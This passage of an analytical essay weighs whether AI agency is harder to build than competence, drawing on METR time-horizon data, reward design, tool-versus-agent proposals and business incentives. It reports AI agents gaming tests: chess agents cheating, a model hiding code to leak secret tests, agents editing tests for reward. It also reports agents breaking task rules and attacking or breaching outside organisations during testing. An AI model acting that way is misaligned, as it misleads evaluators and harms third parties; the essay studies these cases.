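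Reinforcement learning on long tasks is selection of that kind. The chess agents running o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, tried to cheat without a hint. Agents running the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after being told that ordinary play wouldn't work. This fits the thesis, though the models differed in many other ways.

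*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) points out that tests for AI agents mix up intelligence with agency, because they typically measure reasoning, the choice of tools and the rate of completed tasks. If a new model finishes more tasks than an old one, it may be pursuing the goal more persistently or just making fewer mistakes. *Agency from a causal perspective* adds that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence, which it measures by how similar a system's goal is across decisions. A satellite navigation system pursues its goal quite well but shows no sign of trying to preserve itself.

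A fairer test would train two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one on questions answered in a single step and the other on tasks that take hundreds of steps. Researchers would stop training when the copies were equally good at the individual skills involved, then give both a long task of an unfamiliar kind. If the copy trained on single questions replanned after setbacks as persistently as the other, training for competence alone would have produced agency. If it gave up or lost track of the goal, premise 1 would be right about that model, although builders could add the missing agency just by choosing longer training tasks.

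Selection also does not have to give machines the drives that evolution gave animals. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire instincts to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people guide the development of AI with some foresight, which makes it more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. This is a good reason to expect less aggression but not less agency. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs to chase sheep without eating them, and a good sheepdog still pursues its goal with great persistence.

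## Whether agency is harder to build than competence

The second premise of the argument from convenience is that agency is harder to build than competence, or at least less convenient. Making a competent language model act is easy. This outline of an agent loop leaves out little that matters:

```
history = [goal, available tools]
repeat up to 500 times:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished": stop
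    result = run(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
```

Suppose the goal is to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The model might first output a command to run the shop's tests. The program runs them, adds the error message to the history and calls the model again, so its next choice can take the error into account. The loop's six lines are not specific to shops, and any planning happens inside the model, so the same lines can produce a useless agent or a very good one, depending on which model they call.

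In 2023, programmers put GPT-4 into loops like this in projects such as AutoGPT. The agents often drifted from the task or repeated steps that had already failed, though the same model could answer difficult questions in a single reply. So for language models, competence at answering questions did come first.

Machines could pursue goals long before they had broad competence. By 2013, programs were learning to play Atari games with the score as their only feedback, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. A robot vacuum pursues its goal with almost no knowledge of the world. Premise 2 is therefore false of goal pursuit in general, though it is more plausible for agents that have to work through long and varied tasks.

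### How mistakes add up

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a 95% chance per step, it will finish about once in 170 attempts. A model can therefore answer single questions very well and still fail at almost every long task.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand would go wrong for good, and it would finish about 90% of the time. Noticing mistakes and changing course is part of goal-directed agency, so agency reduces compounding errors, and builders who want long tasks done have a reason to improve it.

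Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Every agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

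### The record on long tasks

METR measures agents by their time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep running. When agents complete a task, they are usually much faster than people.

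GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, or roughly one every five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the method, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so progress has probably sped up.

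The size of the rise should be interpreted with some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

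Even so, a system that pursues a goal through hours of skilled work would have seemed a long way off in 2023. This is strong evidence against any version of premise 2 that says agency is too hard for builders to bother with, but it doesn't show that agency improved separately from competence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, attributes the progress to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks, better use of tools, and better logical reasoning, which would also help a chatbot.

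### The gap between 50% and 80%

An agent that succeeds half the time is of limited use, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would be 5 hours 9 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, although *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, gives it as 4 hours. Either way, the agent is less reliable on fairly short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

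Hamilton (2026) had already found a pattern that fits this. He used a curve with one more adjustable number, *k*:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

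| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Chance of finishing a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

For Claude Mythos Preview, a *k* of about 0.7 would produce the 3-hour figure, and a *k* of about 0.8 would produce the 4-hour figure. Both estimates of *k* are rough because 16 hours is only a lower bound for the model's 50% horizon.

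In February 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But the data can't settle which curve is right. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. So nobody knows how long a task today's agents can do with the reliability that much useful work requires.

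Hamilton thinks the falling failure rate suggests that agents overcome problems as they go. Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to his first paper. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, agents fail the hard ones early, and most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones. The average failure rate would then fall even if no agent ever overcame a problem.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its failures come more from missing competence than from unreliable agency. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Many of the failures were therefore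 not due to bad luck partway through a task, and GPT-5 apparently couldn't do certain tasks at all.

The comparison with people is better evidence for premise 2. In METR's data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed at 6% of 12-hour tasks, but Ord noticed that they still succeeded at more than 20%. Hamilton estimates *k* for people at 0.37, which predicts 22%. He also found that more capable AI models fail less often overall but don't have a lower *k*. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, and larger models haven't acquired that ability. However, the human figures combine people of different skill, which would lower *k* by itself, and Hamilton warns that he had little data for estimating *k*.

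### What long tasks cost to train

During initial training, a language model gets a correction for every piece of text it predicts, so a page of text gives it hundreds. Reinforcement learning on a long task may give it only a single score at the end. Ord pointed out in 2025 that this leaves very little feedback for each training run. If an agent takes 400 actions to build a website and the score is pass or fail, the score provides at most one bit of information about all those actions together, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

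A pass/fail score usually gives trainers less than one bit of information per attempt. If an agent fails 99% of the time, they learn about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because nearly every result is a failure they already expected. Compounding errors make this worse, since an agent that is right on 95% of steps will hardly ever pass a 100-step task. Even when it passes, the score doesn't show which actions helped. Each attempt also takes computing time and may involve waiting for programs to run.

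Trainers can start with short tasks and lengthen them as the agent improves, or give rewards for partial progress. These methods evidently work to some extent, given how quickly time horizons have risen. But they cost more for each useful correction than learning from text does, and this is probably the best reason to say that agency is harder to build. (It is also a reason to expect agency to follow competence, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds before it has anything to reinforce.)

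### Rewards that agents game

Rewarding partial progress is also difficult because somebody has to specify what counts as progress, and an agent may find a way to collect the reward without doing the job. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests could earn the reward by editing the tests.

This has become a practical problem even for measurement. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because they were easy to game (METR, 2026). In June, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent loop (METR, 2026). In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

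The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. Metavert reports about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

An agent that hacks its own test is pursuing a goal with skill and persistence. Its trainers produced goal-directed agency but failed to direct it at the job they wanted done. So the difficulty of specifying rewards supports premise 2 only if "agency" means useful agency.

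Competence can go wrong in the same way. A chatbot that learns from human raters may flatter them instead of giving accurate answers. But a person can check a chatbot's reply before relying on it, whereas an agent may have taken hundreds of actions before anyone checks them.

### Examinations and jobs

Leading models now score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks on a computer, the reported rate of full completion in June 2026 was 20.6%. This gap seems to show clearly that agency lags behind competence.

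The figure is even lower on a newer test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has long tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design, and agents get up to eight hours for each. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, gives the best result as 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5, at an average cost of about $51 a task. Every model scored zero in law. In finance, where an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files, only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero.

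Some of the low scores have nothing to do with agency. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when the three fields where the filters applied are excluded. The models also broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, which is a different failure from giving up or losing track.

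Comparing a question set with an agent test is also unfair because a multiple-choice question has one part, which a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time, while a job may have 20 parts that must all be right. If a model is right on 92% of the parts, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete about 19% of such jobs. This is close to the OSWorld figure, even though the model is as good at each part as a strong candidate is at examination questions. Low completion rates therefore don't show that agents lack a special ability that question-answering models have.

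Everitt and colleagues' method, which compares an agent's result with what it could achieve by fully using its skills, would be a better test. Researchers would ask the agent to do each part of a GDPx task separately, use the results to work out how often it should finish the whole task, and compare that with how often it does. If the two rates matched, the agent's failures would be due to a lack of competence. If it finished much less often than expected, perhaps because it skipped checks or forgot an instruction from hours earlier, the difference would measure how far its agency lagged behind its competence.

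### Agents at work in AI companies

Tests leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. Data from inside companies are less tidy but more directly relevant to premise 2.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless said it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Interventions are hard to interpret because a researcher may step in when the agent is stuck or when they have changed their mind about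 what they want. A human intern would also need some guidance in a day's work.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives rates for agents that worked without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are much lower than METR's tests would suggest, but they rose quickly, and by a larger factor for the longer tasks. In October, success also fell less with length than it would under a constant failure rate. If doubling the length squared the chance of success, a rate of 46% would fall to 21%, whereas the agents managed 35%. (People decide which tasks to hand over, so the longer ones may be relatively easy.)

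Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same company data. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. He says extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, and argues that the gap is growing.

The two pictures are compatible. If we take 3 and 6 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks and fit Hamilton's curve to the October figures, we get a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. This is a crude estimate from two points, but it shows that an agent can complete many long tasks and still fail a fair number of short ones. Some of these short-task failures may have causes other than an inability to keep pursuing a goal. The request may be ambiguous or impossible, which Naam tries to adjust for, or it may need knowledge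 of the company that the agent doesn't have.

OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work support the same conclusion. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Monitoring takes patience and attention to a standing goal, which one might expect to be the hard part of agency. Agents may have succeeded at it more often because it needs less skill than the other tasks.

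### Work that nobody can mark quickly

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models kept improving on tasks that could be checked automatically, but remained weaker on tasks that depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

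Scoring an argument is a short task that needs hardly any agency, since a model only has to read the argument and give a mark. If models do this badly but write complicated software well, then the need to act can't be the only thing that makes an ability hard to build. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This difficulty affects judgement both in a single reply and over a long project.

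Premise 2 is still partly right, because agents face such choices more often than chatbots do. A chatbot can let the user decide which of three research ideas is worth pursuing, while an agent working alone has to pick one and spend a week on it. Chai and Railton say it remains an open question how far larger models alone will provide reliable planning over long periods.

Physical work adds another difficulty. Chai and Railton describe a household robot that has to keep the kitchen stocked. It must learn what the family eats, move jars to see what is behind them, find the dates on packets and put everything back without knocking anyone over. They think this takes more complex reasoning and planning than replying to prompts, and they report that robots remain largely in research and early deployment. But a robot that drops a jar may have pursued its goal well and lacked only dexterity.

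### Curiosity and self-chosen tasks

Language models became competent at answering questions before they could pursue assigned goals over many steps. Companies have since trained them to pursue such goals, which takes more resources for each useful correction, but they remain unreliable on long or vague tasks. Initiative, in the sense of starting without a fresh instruction, can require only a timer. Goals that arise from the system itself need separate treatment, because researchers have been building simple versions since before modern language models existed.

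Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agent, which was driven by hunger and thirst, some agents are driven by curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a learning program could reward itself for finding things that improved its model of the world. In a well-known version from 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave an agent a reward equal to its error in predicting what would happen next, so it received more reward in places it couldn't yet predict well. The agent got through more than 30% of the first level of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* without using the game's score. It also learned to avoid enemies, probably because dying sent it back to a part of the game it could already predict.

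Prediction error has an awkward flaw as a reward. A television showing random static is unpredictable forever, so an agent that seeks prediction errors may stand and watch it. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel, and the agent became much slower at learning to reach the goal. One remedy is to reward progress instead:

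reward = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

An agent whose prediction error in a new corridor falls from 10 to 6 gets a reward of 4, but if its error for the static stays at 10, it gets no reward there and has a reason to move on. Measuring progress reliably is harder than this example suggests, because the agent has to compare its predictions for similar situations at different times.

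Other agents choose their own tasks. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". In 2020, Cédric Colas and colleagues built a simulated agent that received descriptions of what it had done, recombined the words to describe things it had never done, and then practised doing them. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a single language model writes coding and reasoning problems and then tries to solve them, while a program checks the answers. Chai and Railton think this approach could extend AlphaZero's way of learning to more subjects.

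The model that sets the problems gets no reward for a problem it always solves or never solves. For any other problem, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in seven of eight gives 0.125. Training therefore favours problems that are difficult but possible for the model, and these change as the model improves, without a person choosing them.

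Simple endogenous goals are therefore not especially hard to add. A basic curiosity reward takes little more code than an ordinary one, though getting useful behaviour from it takes a good deal of experiment. Agents with such goals have much more freedom over what to do next than a coding agent with a bug to fix. But they choose tasks by a rule their designers set, and they can't replace that rule. Absolute Zero can't switch from coding problems to some other kind of task, for example, and a curiosity-driven agent can't give up curiosity as a goal.

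Nobody has shown that a machine sets its own final ends, and it's hard to say how difficult that would be to build. If engineers let an agent rewrite its own curiosity formula, the agent would need a standard for deciding whether the new formula was better. A standard supplied by the designers would be the agent's real final end, and without any standard the change would be arbitrary. People face the same problem, and they revise their ends by judging some of the things they care about in light of others. An agent with several broad goals and the ability to alter each of them might do something similar. Researchers could look for this by checking whether the agent gives up a goal that conflicts with the rest, and whether it keeps to that decision after the reward for the old goal returns.

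## Whether near-human competence needs agency, and which systems get built

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence and scores how reliable each part of the prediction is. It doesn't decide which protein to study or test its predictions in a laboratory. Chai and Railton cite it as a system that people don't usually call an agent, because it only predicts. Yet it can predict in minutes a structure that might take a skilled researcher months of experiments to determine.

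The third premise of the argument from convenience is that near-human competence in general can work without agency, as AlphaFold does. AlphaFold alone can't establish this, because it has only one skill. But several writers have described how a system with much broader skills could also work without agency.

### Tools, services and a machine scientist

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that a general AI could be a tool like Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, from a critique of a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, they can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick them into accepting the first.

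Karnofsky described a tool as calculating which action would do best by some measure, given its data, and then showing the user the result in a helpful form. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so they could build a very capable planner and leave out the instruction to act.

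A hospital manager might ask such a tool how to shorten waiting times. If it lacked the data to answer, it would recommend what to collect instead of collecting it. Karnofsky allowed that people could later stop reviewing some of these recommendations, once experience had shown that the tool's requests for data were safe. That is sensible, but each review they drop makes the tool a little more like an agent.

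In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed instead that general intelligence could belong to a collection of AI services, without any single machine having it. For example, a translation service would translate better with a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. He argues that training a component intensively for a limited task narrows what it does and leaves it no spare time to think about unrelated goals such as world domination.

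The collection is general because the services it provides include developing new ones. If a city wanted an AI that could design bridges, one service would ask what the city needed, others would propose and test designs for the new system, and another would monitor it in use. Some services could compete to offer the best proposal while others looked for faults. The finished bridge designer wouldn't contain the machinery that built it, just as a translation program doesn't need the ability to train translation programs.

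It would be easy to read this as a forecast of a world without AI agents, but Drexler includes stable agents with limited tasks among the services, and he expects people to want AI that plans and acts. What he thinks offers "no compelling value" is a single agent that rewrites itself and does everything. A coding agent that fixes a bug and stops fits his model well. His report therefore gives premise 3 less support than its reputation suggests, since it argues that people can do without one kind of agent, not without agents. (Drexler has since acknowledged that language models seem to make general agents easier to reach than he expected.)

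The third proposal excludes agency more strictly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" in which a world model generates theories that might explain the data and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues want the system to understand the world without having goals in it, and they outline ways to stop agency from emerging unexpectedly.

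They also suggest using it as a guardrail around a more agentic system. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Under one theory, which is 90% likely to be right, the chance of a leak is 1%. Under a rival theory, it is 30%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. If the plant's limit is 2%, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below the limit. This seems a good job for a system that only answers questions, but it assumes that someone has also built an agent that needs a guardrail.

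### Tasks that end with an answer

Whether a non-agent can do a task as well as an agent depends largely on how the task ends.

| Task | What completes it | If the system can only answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | A text | No loss |
| Predicting a protein's shape | A structure | No loss |
| Reading a medical scan | A diagnosis | A doctor still has to treat the patient |
| Repairing a website | A working site | A person runs each command and reports the result |
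| Driving a taxi | Arrival | Nobody can follow the instructions fast enough |

The lower tasks are harder for a tool because each step depends on how the earlier ones turned out. If a website repair takes 20 steps and each has three possible outcomes, a complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰ possibilities, or about 3.5 billion. It is much easier to take one step, look at the result and choose the next.

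A person can do this with a tool by asking it for advice after every step. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that watch someone work and tell them what to do next, while the wearer does all the physical work. The glasses need very little ability to act, but the task still requires agency, and the wearer supplies most of it. So premise 3 is true of such tasks only in the sense that the agency doesn't have to be in the machine.

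Putting a person in the middle has a cost, which the writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016, explains with Amdahl's law. This is a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Here *h* is the human's share of the original time, and *s* is how many times faster the machine becomes. If a trader's approval takes up half the time needed to make a trade, making the machine ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would just double the speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the machine gets faster.

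Gwern also argues that the person's contribution tends to shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Something similar could happen to anyone who approves an AI's plans without being able to evaluate them. One commenter on Karnofsky's argument imagined a tool that displays a plan for peace on earth, which the user can approve by pressing Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left.

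These arguments work well for trading and chess, where speed matters a lot or the machine is much better than the person, but less well for deciding where to build a factory. Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, where fast reactions may help, from strategic ones, where more is at stake, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. He thinks competition gives companies and armies little reason to hand over their strategic decisions. Near-human systems could therefore take over many actions while people keep choosing the larger aims.

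Some tasks that end with an answer need agency along the way. If someone asks which of five suppliers is most likely to go bankrupt, a system may have to find the accounts, notice that one set is out of date, look for a newer one and run some calculations. It may spend an hour choosing actions like these, even though its user sees a tool. Yudkowsky made the related point that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software can search powerfully without being an agent. He was right about route planners, which already have their map, but a system that lacks most of the information it needs has to choose how to get it.

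In a 2021 report on whether advanced AI might try to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many of the tasks people care about involve making plans with a model of the world and carrying them out. He also thought that the most convenient training methods might produce planners, and that planning might arise as a by-product of other sophisticated abilities. He gave a probability of about 80% that there would be strong incentives to build such systems once people could, which left a fair chance that something more like Drexler's services would be good enough.

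### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern argues, more ambitiously, that agents will also be better at answering questions. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to do nothing but answer. It can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what to try next, while a tool is limited to the data and amount of computation its designers gave it.

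A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which an alloy cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 °C, to within one degree. A fixed list of evenly spaced temperatures would require about 1,000 tests. If the engineer instead chooses each test based on the last, starting at 500 °C and halving the remaining range each time, ten are enough. Machine-learning researchers call the general method active learning, and they have proved similar reductions on simple problems.

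But halving a range takes only a few lines of code, and calling it agency makes the term very broad. Gwern uses it this broadly throughout the essay. The essay's list of useful "actions" includes a neural network's attention mechanism and the choice of how quickly to adjust the network's parameters in training. These improve a system's predictions without giving it a goal in the world. AlphaFold also uses attention. If that makes it an agent, premise 3 is false, but only because almost every useful system would count as one.

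The argument is stronger for actions that reveal something nobody knew. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. A large set of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system would learn nothing about gripping from studying them. A robot that tries a movement, sees how close it came and tries a better one can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Chai and Railton add that its successor AlphaZero improved as its developers removed human input, and they conclude that every action is also an experiment.

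This shows that acting helps some systems learn, but not that the finished system has to act. Once AlphaGo has learned, someone can use it only to display good moves. Drexler points out that learning and competence can be separated in machines, although they go together in people. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars that all send their experience to a central training system. A thousand cars collect experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no single car needs to learn on its own. The cars are agents, but a system trained on their recordings could answer questions about road safety without driving.

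The agent that gathers the data can also be human. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, choosing the proteins, growing the crystals and discarding the failures. So Chai and Railton may be right that intelligence depends on action, and premise 3 could still be true of AlphaFold, because the scientists had already acted.

Language models are the largest test of Gwern's argument so far, and the result is mixed. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of training Gwern expected to fall behind. A computer scientist who replied to the essay argued that such training is hard to beat at turning computation into intelligence, so large static models would do most of the intellectual work even if agents put them to use. Others answered that the text came from people pursuing goals, so the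 models had in effect learned from the behaviour of agents. Reinforcement learning has since made language models much better at mathematics and programming, which is closer to what Gwern predicted.

Chai and Railton give another reason to expect learning through action to matter more in future. A model that stops learning when training ends may do badly in a new environment. Drexler's central training can deal with a new road sign, because thousands of cars will soon see it. It helps less with the habits of one family or the unwritten rules of one office, which a system may have to discover by trying things and noticing what goes wrong. A human assistant learns most of a job this way, so a machine that couldn't learn this way would fall short of near-human competence in that job.

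### What is convenient to build and what pays

The fourth premise is that builders take the convenient route. "Convenient" is ambiguous, since a system can be easy to build but hard to sell. Gwern accepts that systems with more agency are harder to implement and may cost much more to train, but expects builders to make them anyway, because people want results. Someone who opens Google Maps, for example, would rather be at their destination without having driven there than get excellent directions.

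If Gwern is right, premise 4 is true only when "convenient" means convenient for the customer. Suppose a report takes an office worker two hours with the help of a chatbot, which costs the company $100. An agent can attempt the report alone for $10, and the worker then spends half an hour, or $25, checking the result. If the agent has failed, the worker starts again with the chatbot. When the agent's chance of success is *p*, the expected cost is

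35 + (1 − *p*) × 100

The agent is cheaper if *p* is above 35%. At 50%, the expected cost is $85, so an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. But a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake that costs the company $5,000 adds $50, which makes the chatbot the better choice. A company should therefore use agents first where mistakes are easy to catch or undo. Programming is a good example, because tests catch many errors and a programmer can restore the previous version.

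*The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling takes more commitment than the "exploring or developing" that nearly all the developers in the IBM survey reported. We would not expect this rise if the main obstacle were that agents are inconvenient. Most large firms, however, were still not scaling agents.

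The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so the rise in adoption can't be explained by a visible rise in the number of firms that profit from AI. Some firms are probably buying agents because they expect profits later or because their competitors are buying them. The unchanged share doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because a firm in the 37% may have gained more than it did the year before, and new systems often cost money before they save any.

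Agents have been used most in software, where the evidence also shows more activity than results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not increase correspondingly.

One explanation is Amdahl's law. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster (a 180% increase) and nothing else changes, releases will rise by 30% if coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users. This calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as more speed. If the explanation is right, the work people still do around the agent limits releases, which gives companies a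 reason to automate more of it. Another explanation, suggested by the flat downloads, is that some of the extra software wasn't worth having.

AI companies use agents more heavily than their customers do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings and sells the product it is describing, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as part of a campaign against building superintelligent AI, agrees that laboratories are trying to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The sellers and their critics have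 opposite interests but agree on this motive, so they are probably right about it.

Even a company that starts with a pure tool might not stay with it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If a shopkeeper asks for the cheapest way to run an online shop for a year, the correct answer may be to let the AI run it. The title is misleading, since the tool can give this answer without wanting anything. The shopkeeper wants the shop to run cheaply, and may take the advice for that reason.

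### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The strongest commercial argument for less autonomous systems is the risk that an agent will do something nobody asked for. In 2012, for example, faulty automated trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern points out that automated trading firms can't practically keep many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, it is hard for anyone to step in before the losses grow.

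In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the attack in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the breaches, the earliest in April, happened during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

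Both companies lost time as a result. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

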